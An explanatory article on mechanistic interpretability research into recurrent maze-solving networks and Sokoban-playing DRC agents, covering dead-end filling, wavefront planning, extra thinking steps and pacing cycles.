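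An Alignment Forum post, *understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, describes similar behaviour in a recurrent convolutional network and calls it "back-filling". The rule it gives is simpler and matches dead-end filling exactly.

A stricter comparison would check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's after every iteration, not just at the end. According to Knutson and colleagues, *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms* (Schwarzschild et al., 2023) provides some evidence of this closer match.

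### Why training might favour filling

The training mazes have no loops, so closing the dead ends always leaves the correct route. Filling also needs little memory, because whether to close a cell depends only on which neighbouring cells are still open. A flood, by contrast, has to store distances or directions to recover the route.

The researcher who examined the 33×33 maze suggested that speed was the reason. Training scores the network after a random number of iterations, which should favour methods that finish early. Dead-end filling finishes sooner than a flood when the route is long and leaves few cells for dead ends, but the flood can be faster on mazes with short routes.

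The pressure to finish early may also have been weak. In the best published maze networks, the answer after 30 iterations had 99% of the weight in the training loss, and 30 iterations are enough for either method.

### The same wrong answers

Knutson and colleagues first posted their study in October 2024 and published it at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2026. They tested two trained networks with 0.78 million parameters each. DT-Net is the recurrent network with recall and progressive loss. PI-Net, from Anil and colleagues, is an implicit network, meaning its answer comes from a state that the repeated block leaves unchanged.

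The researchers first tested both networks on loop-free mazes of ten sizes from 9×9 to 99×99, with 100 mazes of each size. DT-Net solved every maze when it ran for 3,000 iterations, which fits both flooding and filling. A 99×99 maze has 2,500 lattice cells, and a front moving at DT-Net's maximum speed could cross all of them in about 2,000 iterations, even if they formed a single straight corridor.

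PI-Net did almost as well on the smaller mazes but got worse above 59×59. Its accuracy was the same after 1,000 and 3,000 iterations, so the drop wasn't caused by too few iterations. Its iterations aren't comparable with DT-Net's, because PI-Net finds its unchanging state with Broyden's method, a numerical procedure that uses stored earlier states to adjust the whole state at each iteration. How it combines the stored states depends on the whole image, so information doesn't have to travel from neighbour to neighbour. With a limit of 40 stored states, which seems to have been the original setting, PI-Net failed on every 49×49 maze, so Knutson and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000.

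The researchers then wrote a program for dead-end filling and compared its masks with the networks' on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, many with loops. DT-Net's output matched the program's on 98.8% of the mazes.

On a loop-free maze, a match only shows that both answers are correct, because only one mask is correct. Mazes with loops are more informative because filling makes predictable mistakes on them. If the route splits into two arms that rejoin, filling leaves both arms white, even if one is much longer. If a side corridor ends in a loop, filling leaves the corridor and the loop white. DT-Net gave the same wrong answers. A network that simply became unreliable on unfamiliar mazes would be unlikely to match these masks so often.

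PI-Net matched the program much less often, but its masks often looked like the program's with a few white segments missing. Knutson and colleagues think PI-Net may have learned a less successful approximation of filling.

Running DT-Net for more than 30 iterations didn't change its outputs on mazes with loops. Dead-end filling would produce this result, because no cell is left to close once the dead ends are gone. A network that stops improving with more iterations may therefore have finished a procedure that can't solve the problem, rather than stopped working properly.

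### Starts with more than one opening

Dead-end filling never closes the start, so it works just as well when the start has several open neighbours. In the training mazes, the start always had exactly one open neighbour. When Knutson and colleagues chose the start at random, DT-Net's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 1.00 to 0.72, and PI-Net's fell from 1.00 to 0.94. A random start can still be a dead end, and DT-Net solved all the 9×9 mazes with such starts, so its failure rate on starts with several open neighbours must be higher than 28%.

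Knutson and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the number of openings rose, and that many errors were in or right beside the start cell. Other masks lacked large parts of the route. The researchers found no clear pattern in the failures, and more iterations didn't help.

The proportion of failures stayed about the same in larger mazes. If the fault could occur anywhere along the route, longer routes should have produced more failures. The problem therefore seems to originate at the start position, even when it affects cells farther away. DT-Net may have learned to handle the start position correctly only when walls surround it on three sides, because training never required anything else.

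These failures show that DT-Net has not learned dead-end filling as a general method. Knutson and colleagues say it emulates the algorithm, at least when the start is a dead end.

### Adding loops to the training mazes

On loop-free mazes, finding the shortest route and removing the dead ends give the same answer, so the training examples can't show which of the two the designers want. Knutson and colleagues suggest that DT-Net's failures on mazes with loops may be goal misgeneralization. They also ask whether such networks learn the simplest algorithm that fits their training data.

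To see whether more varied data would help, they trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with different amounts of percolation. A 9×9 maze has 40 possible passages, 24 of which are already open. With a percolation of 0.01, each of the other 16 has a 1% chance of opening, so about 15% of the mazes contain at least one loop.

Even this small change greatly improved DT-Net's average accuracy over all the test mazes. The researchers suggest that the network may have switched to a method that can handle loops, but they couldn't identify one. DT-Net's masks were also harder to match with any algorithm. A new implicit network, IT-Net, also improved, but less abruptly.

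Both networks became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes as the percolation in training increased. DT-Net solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly when it was trained only on loop-free mazes. Training on loops therefore seems to have replaced a method that worked at any size with one that handles more kinds of maze but depends more on size.

Part of this decline may simply be due to the number of loops. The same percolation creates more loops in a larger maze because there are more walls to open. At a percolation of 0.01, a 9×9 maze gains an average of 0.16 passages, while a 29×29 maze gains about 2. Larger test mazes with loops therefore differ from the training mazes in the number of loops as well as in the distances.

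*MazeNet* (2024), which uses the same kind of architecture and progressive training, shows what a different method might look like. Its mazes have loops, created by randomly removing walls, and several marked points that the network has to join with the shortest set of paths. In the intermediate outputs, exploratory paths start at the marked points, then intensify and become stable once they connect. This is the opposite of dead-end filling, which starts at the dead ends. The loops may have encouraged this method, but the task was different too, so the comparison can't isolate their effect.

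### Correct answers from a state that keeps changing

*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* suggests that its networks succeed because their internal state converges to a fixed point, a state that further iterations leave unchanged. Knutson and colleagues tested this by running DT-Net for 3,400 iterations and analysing its last 400 states. They measured the distance between successive states,

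rⱼ = ‖uⱼ₊₁ − uⱼ‖,

which should fall to zero if the state settles. They also used topological data analysis, a set of methods for describing the shape of a cloud of points, to count how many separate clusters the states formed and whether they traced out loops.

The state usually ended up alternating between two points. The table shows how many of 100 loop-free mazes of each size led to each kind of behaviour in DT-Net:

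| Long-run behaviour of the state | 9×9 | 19×19 | 29×29 | 39×39 | 49×49 | 59×59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles at one point | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates between two points | 79 | 88 | 95 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Alternates between two loops | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Other patterns | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DT-Net's answers were correct anyway. PI-Net's state settled on every maze, but its accuracy was lower on large ones. In these two networks, at least, a settled state doesn't indicate a correct answer.

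The answer can stay the same while the state changes. Suppose the state consists of two numbers and the output layers read only the first. If the state alternates between (3, 1) and (3, −1), the answer never changes, but the distance between successive states is always 2. A program that stops the network when this distance falls below 0.01 would never stop it.

This could produce a false negative in a stopping-time test. The experimenter would record the full iteration budget as the stopping time for almost every maze, and a plot of stopping time against solution length would be flat even if the network had reached the correct mask sooner on short routes than on long ones.

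Comparing each state with the one two iterations earlier would fix the problem for two-point cycles, which make up most of the table. It wouldn't work for states that alternate between two loops, because these keep moving round them. Checking the mask avoids both problems, although the experimenter has to decide how white a pixel must be. In one example from *MazeNet*, the correct paths were visible by iteration 23, before they were solidly white. *MazeNet* therefore adds a termination condition that recognizes when the maze is essentially solved.

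The alternation also affects how to define the settled cells that a front leaves behind. In DT-Net, a cell may have to count as settled once its output stops changing or its state enters its final cycle.

### Dead ends first in NeuralSolver

Esteves, Vasco and Melo (2024) observed a similar order in a different kind of network, NeuralSolver. It repeatedly applies a ConvLSTM, the type of layer used in the Sokoban agents, and receives the original picture at every iteration. In one of its tasks, it only has to give the next move from the player's position towards the goal. They trained it ten times on pictures 7 to 15 pixels wide, and each time it then chose the correct move in every test maze 129 pixels wide.

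To see how information spread, Esteves and colleagues mapped the difference between the network's state at each iteration and its final state. In a 35×35 maze, the dead ends reached their final values first, and by iteration 90 the remaining difference traced the route from the player to the goal. The predicted move became correct only after the state around the player had settled.

A flood from the goal should settle positions near the goal first and the tips of distant dead ends among the last. The maps instead fit a front that starts at the dead ends, although Esteves and colleagues base this conclusion on only two example mazes and say just that the network "appears" to work this way.

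However, the maps only partly fit the simplest form of filling. In that form, cells on the route stay open throughout, so they should look settled from the first iteration, but in NeuralSolver they were the last to settle. The network may pass further information along the route after closing the dead ends, or each position's state may depend on whether its neighbours have settled.

In a 61×61 maze, the network gave the correct move before it had found the whole route. Dead-end filling can explain this, because closing a short dead end beside the player can leave the correct move as the only option long before a wavefront from the goal would reach the player.

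In a network that outputs only the next move, stopping time may therefore be only weakly related to solution length, even if the network computes by wavefront. An experimenter would have to compare stopping time with both the depth of the dead ends around the player and the distance to the goal.

### One local rule, two possible fronts

The close match between DT-Net and dead-end filling rules out floods that find the shortest route by counting distances, because these would choose the shorter arm of a loop. It doesn't rule out every flood, because a single rule can produce either dead-end filling or a flood from both ends, depending only on its starting values.

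In this rule, every open cell sends a signal, either yes or no, to each of its open neighbours. The signal from a cell x to a neighbour y is

- yes, if x is the start or the goal;
- yes, if x receives a yes from any neighbour other than y;
- no, in all other cases.

The mask contains the start, the goal and every cell that receives a yes from at least two neighbours.

If all signals start as yes, the tip of each dead end switches to no in the first iteration, because it has no other neighbour that could send it a yes. The change then moves inwards and removes the dead end from the mask. This process, called dead-end filling, takes about 30 iterations in the example maze with the 30-cell dead end.

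If all signals start as no, yes spreads outward from S and G. A cell on the route enters the mask once it has received a yes from both sides. This flood from both ends takes about 20 iterations in the same maze.

Both versions end with the same mask, even in mazes with loops. A yes that enters a loop travels round it in both directions, so every cell on the loop receives a yes from two sides and stays in the mask. This flood would therefore make the same mistakes as filling. An experimenter can tell the two apart only by looking at the intermediate masks or at how long the network takes.

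The signal rule would also explain how DT-Net recovers when researchers replace its state with one from a different maze. Simple filling never reopens a closed cell, so cells closed in the other maze could block the route permanently. Under the signal rule, each cell keeps recalculating its signals, so in a loop-free maze correct values spread inwards from the tips of the dead ends and replace the old errors. There is no direct evidence that DT-Net uses this rule, but a network could use it with a fixed number of channels per cell, since no cell has more than four neighbours.

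A front that starts at the dead ends still explains DT-Net's intermediate outputs better. But the network's need for more iterations on larger mazes fits both versions, because both pass information from cell to cell along the corridors. This growth in iterations can therefore be evidence of local propagation, but it doesn't show where the front starts. Knutson and colleagues measured accuracy at different iteration budgets, which doesn't separate the effect of solution length from that of dead-end depth.

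## Sokoban agents given extra thinking steps

A maze network can run for hundreds of iterations before giving its answer, but a DRC agent has to move after every few ticks, and in Sokoban one bad push can make the level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues tested whether DRC agents would play better if they had to stand still for up to 10 thinking steps at the start of each level. They trained the agents on "unfiltered" levels, the ordinary output of the level generator, and tested them on a harder "medium" set. Five networks each played the same 5,000 levels, and the success rate rose by about 5%.

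A plain LSTM, whose memory has no grid structure, showed no such improvement. But plain LSTMs also played much worse in general. One with three layers and three ticks solved 74% of the unfiltered levels, compared with 99% for DRC(3,3), and the one tested with extra thinking steps was smaller. It may have failed on medium levels for reasons that extra steps couldn't fix.

The size of the gain also depends on the test levels. To make the medium set, Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1) whose memory they reset at every step. It solved about 95% of ordinary levels. They then generated new levels and kept only those that this agent failed to solve in ten attempts. The agent had one tick for each decision and couldn't carry any work over to the next, so the medium set is biased towards levels that need longer computation. On unfiltered levels the gain must be much smaller, because DRC(3,3) fails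 only 1% of them.

### Six steps, or ten

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own agents and found that six thinking steps raised the success rate of DRC(3,3) on medium levels by 4.7%. Without thinking steps, their agent solved 76.6% of these levels. If the 4.7% means percentage points, six steps let it solve about a fifth of the levels it would otherwise have failed. The 2019 experiment used up to ten steps and found a gain of about 5%.

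The success rate dropped slightly beyond 16 thinking steps. A finished wavefront would leave the plan unchanged, so the success rate should stay flat. The drop may occur because the agent rarely encounters an unchanged image for so long in training.

Taufeeque and colleagues measured the benefit of thinking as the success rate with eight thinking steps minus the rate with none. Most of this benefit appeared within the first 70 million of 2 billion environment steps of training, and it grew slightly until about 200 million. It then held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. They speculate that the agent learned when to take its time on medium levels, for instance by walking in circles before pushing anything.

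Another, simpler explanation for the decline is that the agent had fewer failures left for extra thinking to fix. It solved 47.9% of medium levels after 100 million training steps and 76.6% at the end, so the share it failed fell from about 52% to 23%. Many more failures remained on hard levels.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained another DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps. They gave it between zero and five thinking steps on 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels, and it did better on both sets with thinking steps. Three groups of agents therefore show the effect, though all have nearly the same design and learned from the same collection of levels.

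Bush and colleagues also trained two agents that each apply nine layers per move. DRC(1,9) applies one layer nine times, while DRC(9,1) applies nine different layers once each.

| Agent | Unfiltered levels solved | Extra ticks in five thinking steps | Additional medium levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,9) | 84.9% | 45 | 0.8% |
| DRC(9,1) | 94.2% | 5 | 5.3% |

DRC(9,1) gained more from the extra thinking steps than DRC(1,9), despite getting far fewer extra ticks. This makes some sense if a plan grows by one square per tick, because DRC(1,9) can extend a plan by nine squares before its first move, while DRC(9,1) can extend it by only one and has more to gain from waiting. But DRC(1,9) was also the weaker player, and it may have gained little because a single layer can't solve the harder levels however long it runs.

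### Longer solutions and more thinking steps

If a front has to cover the solution before the agent can act on it, levels with longer solutions should need more thinking steps. Taufeeque and colleagues used A* to find each level's shortest solution, then grouped the levels by the fewest thinking steps with which the agent solved them. For DRC(3,3), levels that needed more thinking steps had longer solutions on average.

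That is the direction a wavefront predicts, but the grouping can create such a pattern by itself. Suppose thinking does nothing except make the agent play a little differently each time, so that every setting amounts to a new attempt. The agent solves a 20-move level with a probability of 90% on each attempt and a 40-move level with a probability of 50%. With 100 levels of each kind, the groups would look like this:

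| Attempt on which the agent first succeeds | 20-move levels | 40-move levels | Average solution length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 50 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 | 25 | 35 |
| 3 | about 1 | about 12 | 39 |

The average rises steeply even though thinking had no effect. A stopping time avoids part of this problem because it requires the answer to stay correct afterwards. The smallest number of thinking steps that leads to success has no such requirement, so the agent could solve a level with four steps and fail it with six.

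The smaller agent DRC(1,1) provides a rough control. Extra thinking steps also let it solve more levels, but they didn't change the average solution length. If repeated attempts alone produced the pattern, DRC(1,1) should have shown it too, unless the long levels were so hard that it never solved them.

The DRC(1,1) result, however, is hard to reconcile with the wavefront hypothesis. This agent runs one tick per step instead of three. A front that moved equally far per tick would need three times as many thinking steps to cover the same route, so the relation with length should have been easier to see. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that DRC(1,1) has limited planning capacity. If its plans fade after a short distance, extra time can't help with long routes. That would explain why the average doesn't keep rising, but not why it doesn't rise even among the levels within the agent's reach.

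Taufeeque and colleagues also compared thinking steps with the number of game positions that A* examines before solving a level, and found at most a weak correlation. Their A* estimates the remaining work by adding up each box's distance to its nearest target, ignoring walls, so it examines many positions when walls block the direct way or several boxes share the same nearest target. A network that computes by local updates doesn't examine positions one at a time, so the two measures need not be correlated.

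The weak correlation doesn't rule out search, because a network could search with a better estimate than A* had. The researchers also found no place where the agent stores a value for each of several competing plans. They conclude with low confidence that DRC(3,3) does not generate complete plans and then choose the best among them.

### Several trips in one number

Solution length is a poor measure of the distance a front has to travel in Sokoban. A solution contains several trips, and a network that updates every square at once could plan them in parallel. Consider two invented levels in which the solution takes 36 moves, 12 of them spent walking between pushes:

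| | Level A | Level B |
|---|---|---|
| Distances the four boxes travel | 6, 6, 6 and 6 squares | 1, 1, 1 and 21 squares |
| Solution length | 36 moves | 36 moves |
| Ticks to plan all four routes at one square per tick | 6 | 21 |
| Thinking steps that DRC(3,3) needs | 1 | 6 |

The last row allows for the three ticks that the agent always runs before its first move. If the front grew from both ends of each route, the number of ticks would halve. Either way, planning time depends on the longest box route and hardly at all on the total length. A wavefront could therefore produce only a weak relation between thinking steps and solution length, even if it explained the agent's computation perfectly.

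Conversely, a clear relation could have causes other than a wavefront. Longer solutions offer more opportunities for a push that makes the puzzle unsolvable. They may also depend more on the order in which the player moves the boxes, and choosing an order takes time even if every route is short. A better comparison would keep solution length and the number of boxes constant and vary the longest box route.

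### A greedy first push

Taufeeque and colleagues propose that thinking steps help mainly by preventing hasty moves. They recorded when the agent placed each box, and looked separately at the levels it solved with six thinking steps but not without them. In these levels, the agent put the first box on a target about four steps too early when it had no thinking steps, but did not when it had six.

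In one example, a level has boxes A, B and C and matching targets a, b and c. Without thinking steps, the agent moves C one square to the right and then starts pushing A to a. On the way, it blocks B's route to b, and the level becomes unsolvable. After six thinking steps, the agent pushes A to a first, which leaves room for the other two boxes.

In other levels, the extra time changes only how efficiently the agent plays. In one level, the agent wanders back and forth before its first push, but with time to think it goes straight to the correct box. In another, thinking makes it choose a worse order, and it needs more moves.

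Even without thinking steps, the agent usually has some time to plan, because it takes more than six steps on average to place its first box and its memory carries over from one step to the next. Thinking steps should therefore matter most in levels where a tempting push is available almost immediately. The number of thinking steps needed to solve a level then depends partly on where the player starts, which has little to do with the length of the solution.

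This account explains why extra time helps but not what happens during it. The agent may be waiting for a front to arrive from a distant part of the board, or its recurrent state may take a few steps to settle at the start of any level. Taufeeque and colleagues left out the first five steps of every episode when they trained their main plan probes, because the plan was still forming.

If settling were the whole explanation, the gain should level off after about the same number of steps on all levels. The flat result for DRC(1,1) fits this explanation. The plain LSTM is slight evidence against it, since its memory could also settle but it gained nothing from the extra steps. An experimenter could test this directly by showing the agent a different level during the thinking steps and then switching to the real one. Any benefit from general settling should remain after the switch, while a plan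 for the wrong level should be useless or even harmful.

### Corridors of different lengths

Bush and colleagues built levels that separate these explanations better. Each has a corridor with one entrance, and a box and a target at its far end. A second target lies on the entrance square, with a second box beside it, and the player starts next to that box. The correct move is to push the nearby box out of the way. Pushing it onto the entrance target is tempting, but it closes the corridor, and the player can then never reach the box at the far end.

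The agent can tell that the tempting push is wrong only from the situation inside the corridor. If that information has to travel along the corridor, a longer corridor should require more time. The researchers made eight such levels with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, and rotated and reflected them to obtain 80 levels for each length. They counted how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of the levels at each length.

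| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed | Ticks before the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 | 3 |
| 6 squares | 1 | 6 |
| 10 squares | 2 | 9 |
| 14 squares | 3 | 12 |

Every four additional squares required one more thinking step, or three more ticks, which gives a speed of about 1.3 squares per tick. This estimate is coarse because thinking steps come only in whole numbers. Between 6 and 14 squares, the true speed could be from about 0.9 to 2.7 squares per tick.

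This is the clearest evidence for wavefront computation in a Sokoban agent. The board is always the same size, and information can cross it in one environment step. A corridor of 14 squares can't be straight on an 8×8 board, so its ends are closer together than its length suggests. If information traveled directly between them, the agent should not have needed three extra steps. General settling can't easily explain the pattern either, because it would take the same time for every corridor.

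A greedy push still causes the failure in these levels. The wavefront hypothesis also explains how long the agent must wait before it can detect that the push is a mistake.

Four lengths are too few to show that the growth is linear. The rule 1.5·log₂(length) − 3.2, rounded up to the next whole number and never below zero, also gives 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps. Logarithmic growth is unlikely, though, because the DRC probably lacks the connections that path doubling would require. Corridors of 20 or 30 squares would distinguish linear from logarithmic growth, but they would barely fit on the board. The longer corridors must also have more bends, which could slow a front or make the levels harder in some other way.

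### Plans that start at boxes and targets

To see what happens during thinking steps, Bush and colleagues trained two kinds of plan probe. One predicts the direction from which the player will next step onto a square, and the other predicts the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Both can also predict that this will never happen. The simplest probes receive only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, so they have little capacity to compute a plan themselves.

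The researchers scored the probes with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a probe finds most examples of a class and raises few false alarms. In the agent's second layer, the box probe scored above 0.91 for all four directions. A probe given only the original picture of the square scored at most 0.31.

The predicted directions, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues followed these arrows from tick to tick in hand-made levels. Some routes grew forwards from a box, while others grew backwards from a target until they met a box or a route coming the other way. Several routes could grow during the same tick. The researchers call this parallel bidirectional search.

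If the agent's planning is described as wavefronts, they start at the boxes and targets, and the player's position isn't necessary. The agent planned routes between boxes and targets even in levels from which the researchers had removed the player, though in some of these levels it later lost the plan for unknown reasons.

In the corridor levels, the probes show the agent's intended path growing backwards from the box at the far end. In the examples with 14-square corridors, the agent still plans the tempting push after the first thinking step. When the path reaches the entrance, the agent plans to push the nearby box aside instead. The probes thus connect the number of thinking steps with a visible front, which neither success rates nor solution lengths can do.

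The measured speed also roughly fits the path-extending filters from *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which lengthen a path within one layer by one square per tick until it reaches a wall or a target. At that speed, a front would need 14 ticks for the longest corridor, but the agent solved half of these levels with only 12. The agent may gain a little speed by passing some paths from one layer to the next. But the filters come from a different agent, and the most detailed description is of box routes, so the two speeds need not match exactly.

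### Longer and more accurate plans

Averages over ordinary levels show the same growth. Bush and colleagues held their agent still for five steps in 1,000 episodes and applied the probes after each of the 15 ticks. The probes' predictions became more accurate from the first tick to the last in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan in their DRC(3,3) became longer and more accurate over the thinking steps, including between the ticks of a single step. They measured the plan's length by adding up the unbroken chains of arrows that start at boxes.

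"Accurate" here means that the plan matches what the agent later does, not that it solves the level. Accuracy would also rise if the agent first wavered between several bad plans and then settled on one. The plan's growing length is therefore stronger evidence for a wavefront than its rising accuracy.

Taufeeque and colleagues also examined a feed-forward ResNet that plays Sokoban, which has no memory and computes its plan from scratch at each step. Its plan did not improve over the first steps of a level, so the improvement measured in the DRC is unlikely to merely reflect the passage of time in an episode. Within a single step, though, the ResNet's plan improved from layer to layer, so depth seems to partly serve the same function as repetition in the DRC.

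Several interventions show that the agent acts on these plans. Bush and colleagues used levels with a short and a long route, and changed the agent's activations so that its plan followed the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

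The agent's abilities to improve a plan and to benefit from extra thinking time also develop together. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent after every million training steps, up to 50 million. The copies whose plans improved most during thinking steps also solved more medium levels when given those steps. Something else that develops at the same time could cause this correlation, but the correlation and the interventions together make plan growth the most likely reason for the higher success rate.

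A network's plans can grow during thinking steps without any relation between thinking time and solution length. The plans of DRC(1,1) also became longer and more accurate during thinking steps, but the levels it solved after more thinking did not have longer solutions than the others.

The agent also spends some ticks revising its plans. In one level, Bush and colleagues saw the arrow routes for two boxes lead to the same target for three ticks. Only one of the boxes could reach another target, and the agent redirected that box over the next two ticks. In other examples, the agent replaced a short route through a corridor with a longer one because the player couldn't get behind the box to push it. The time these corrections take depends on conflicts between routes, so it adds scatter to any plot of thinking steps against path length.

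Even with these revisions, the agent sometimes misses the shortest route, which a flood that kept recalculating distances would always find. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route after the first steps, the agent found a way round it in all five published examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched in three examples and kept the longer route in two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent may stop searching once it has a complete route.

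### Where more time stops helping

The zigzag levels test how far a plan can extend. The player has to push boxes from the left side of the board to targets on the right, through a series of vertical lanes joined at alternate ends. These levels require few decisions, so a failure is more likely to come from the length of the route than from a difficult choice. DRC(3,3) solved them only up to 15×15, however many thinking steps it was given. In the larger levels, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but couldn't find the rest of the route.

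A wavefront with unlimited range would have needed only a little more time to cover a slightly larger level. The 15×15 level has five lanes of at most 13 squares each, or 65 in total. In a 16×16 level, each lane could be one square longer, which adds five squares to the route. At three squares per environment step, the front would need two more thinking steps, or about seven if the level also had a sixth lane. The agent should therefore have solved larger and larger levels as the number of thinking steps rose.

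A later experiment suggests that the agent failed because the signal had faded, since stronger path-extending weights enabled it to solve a 40×40 level. The failure might instead have come from the new output stage for larger boards, which uses probes to read the next move at every square and then combines the results. On medium levels, this stage agreed with the original output on only 77.9% of moves, so it might have failed to carry out a plan that the recurrent layers had worked out correctly.

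Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the agent on human-designed levels, many of them larger than 10×10 or with more than four boxes. They gave it between 2 and 128 thinking steps, doubling the number each time. It solved 64 of the 484 levels in which both sides were longer than 10 squares. In most level collections, two to four thinking steps helped a little, and more brought no further gain.

There were exceptions in both directions. The agent solved one level with 0 to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more. It solved another level, from a collection called XSokoban, only with 128 steps.

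A long route doesn't explain why the agent needed more than 64 thinking steps to solve the XSokoban level. The largest XSokoban level it solved measures 13×19 squares, with at most 187 inside the outer walls. After 64 thinking steps, the agent had run 192 ticks, enough for a front moving one square per tick to visit every square, and it still failed. The remaining 64 steps must have helped in some other way, perhaps by giving the agent time to revise its choice of targets or by leaving it in a state that happened to work better.

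## Pacing, the steps an agent takes to gain time

The trained DRC sometimes walks in a small circle, or back and forth, and returns to its starting square without touching a box. The game is then unchanged, but the network has run three more ticks for every step. *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024) calls this pacing and suggests that the agent does it to gain time to think. That paper is the first version of the study by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, who added most of the measurements of pacing in later versions.

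Each step of a pacing cycle lowers the agent's score by 0.1 points, while a thinking step does not. If the agent moves to a neighbouring square each time, it can return to its starting square only after an even number of steps, so the shortest cycle takes two. Walking around a 2×2 block of floor takes four steps and gives DRC(3,3) 12 ticks.

The agent was probably pacing in the level where it wandered before its first push. When given thinking steps, it played the same solution without wandering, so the wandering wasn't needed for the solution itself but may have given the agent time to find it.

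### What a four-step pause costs

Suppose the agent would solve a level in 30 moves and place its boxes on moves 9, 16, 23 and 30. It would earn 11 points, and a four-step pause at the start would reduce this by 0.4. But training also discounts later rewards, so that a reward t steps away counts for only 0.97ᵗ of its size. If V is the discounted value of starting immediately, the value of pausing first is

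−0.1 · (1 + 0.97 + 0.97² + 0.97³) + 0.97⁴ · V ≈ −0.38 + 0.885 · V.

In this example, the pause lowers V from about 4.48 to 3.58. This drop of 0.90 points is a fifth of the level's value, and more than half of it comes from the delay.

To see how far the pause must raise the chance of solving the level, we also need the value of failing. Suppose that in a failed attempt the agent places three boxes on schedule, makes the level unsolvable, and loses 0.1 points a step until the time limit, which in training averages about 105 steps. The discounted value of this is −1.27 without the pause and −1.49 with it. If p is the chance of success without the pause and q the chance with it, the pause breaks even when

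4.48p − 1.27(1 − p) = 3.58q − 1.49(1 − q), which gives q ≈ 0.044 + 1.133p.

| Chance of success without the pause | Chance needed with the pause | Rise needed | Rise needed without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27.0% | 7.0 points | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 61.0% | 11.0 points | 1.1 points |
| 76.6% | 91.2% | 14.6 points | 1.7 points |

When the success rate is already above about 84%, no increase can make up for the pause, so pausing can be worthwhile only if it shortens the rest of the solution.

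The example is invented, but its scale seems about right. As the agent's success rate on medium levels rose from 47.9% to 76.6% during training, its average undiscounted return rose by 5.5 points. That is about 19 points for each additional level solved, compared with 18.5 in the example.

On medium levels, six free thinking steps raise the success rate from 76.6% to only 81.3%. An agent that paused for four steps before every such level would therefore lose more than it gained. Pacing can be a net benefit only if the agent does it mainly in levels where a little time makes a large difference, such as those where a tempting first push makes the level unsolvable. The agent also computes while it walks towards a box, which takes no extra steps, so a pause is worthwhile only when the agent has no useful and safe move to make.

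### Where the cycles occur

The researchers ran DRC(3,3) on medium levels and recorded every return to an earlier game state, leaving out cycles that visited the same states as another cycle. They found 13,702 cycles, or about one for every four levels if they used all 50,000 levels in the set. As the cost calculation requires, the agent doesn't pace before every level.

Most of the cycles began within the first five steps, when a pause should be most useful because the plan is still forming and the agent has usually not pushed anything yet. However, an agent whose memory had just been initialized might also wander then for no useful reason.

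The plan probes link the cycles more closely to planning. On hard levels, the probe for box movements had an F1 score of 51% at the steps where cycles began, compared with 68% elsewhere. The plan improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them. It also grew faster during cycles, by 2.03 squares per step compared with 1.37 outside them.

On medium levels, the F1 score rose by 1.40 points per step in cycles and 0.84 outside them. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues took the steps outside cycles from the same points in time, in levels where the agent was not pacing, so the general improvement of plans at the start of a level can't explain the difference.

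The lower starting point may explain the difference, though. A plan with a score of 51% is 49 points short of perfect, and an improvement of 0.96 points closes about 2.0% of that gap. A plan with a score of 68% is 32 points short, and an improvement of 0.60 points closes about 1.9%. Relative to what was left to improve, the plans on hard levels improved at almost the same rate. This is expected, because the network runs three ticks per step whether the agent walks in circles or towards a box.

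The probe results therefore show that the agent paces when its plan is poor, but not that pacing makes the network plan faster. The benefit would come from keeping the game unchanged while the plan improves. But four steps at 0.96 percentage points each raise the score only from 51% to about 55%, so a short cycle doesn't bring the plan up to the usual standard.

### Replacing cycles with thinking time

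If the agent paces to gain time, it should stop pacing when it is given time to think before it acts. Giving DRC(3,3) six thinking steps at the start of each level removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps afterwards. For the smaller agent DRC(1,1), the reduction was about 60%.

The researchers take the lower figure to mean that more of DRC(1,1)'s cycles are accidental. But six thinking steps give DRC(1,1) only 6 extra ticks, compared with 18 for DRC(3,3), so it may keep pacing because it still needs more time. Giving it 18 thinking steps would help decide between these explanations.

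In a second experiment, the researchers replaced individual cycles anywhere in a level. Wherever the agent would have walked a cycle of N steps, they held it still for N thinking steps and then let it continue. In at least 60% of levels, the game then went through the same states as after the original cycle for at least the next 30 steps, which is as long as a typical solution.

The player moves during a cycle, so the network receives a series of different pictures, whereas during thinking steps it receives the same picture each time. The matching games suggest that the moves mattered little and that the agent mainly needed the ticks. This evidence is weaker the more often the games would have matched anyway. In a level with only one sensible solution, the agent might play the same moves after two thinking steps or twenty. Varying the number of thinking steps around N would show whether the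 agent needed about as much time as the cycle provided.

The team's blog post *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that 82.39% of cycles disappeared when the network had thinking time. This figure comes from the second experiment, in which the researchers replaced an N-step cycle with N thinking steps. It is the share of cases in which the agent didn't begin any new cycle in the following N steps. In 86.74% of cases, the agent didn't begin one on the very next step. The 75% figure comes from the first experiment.

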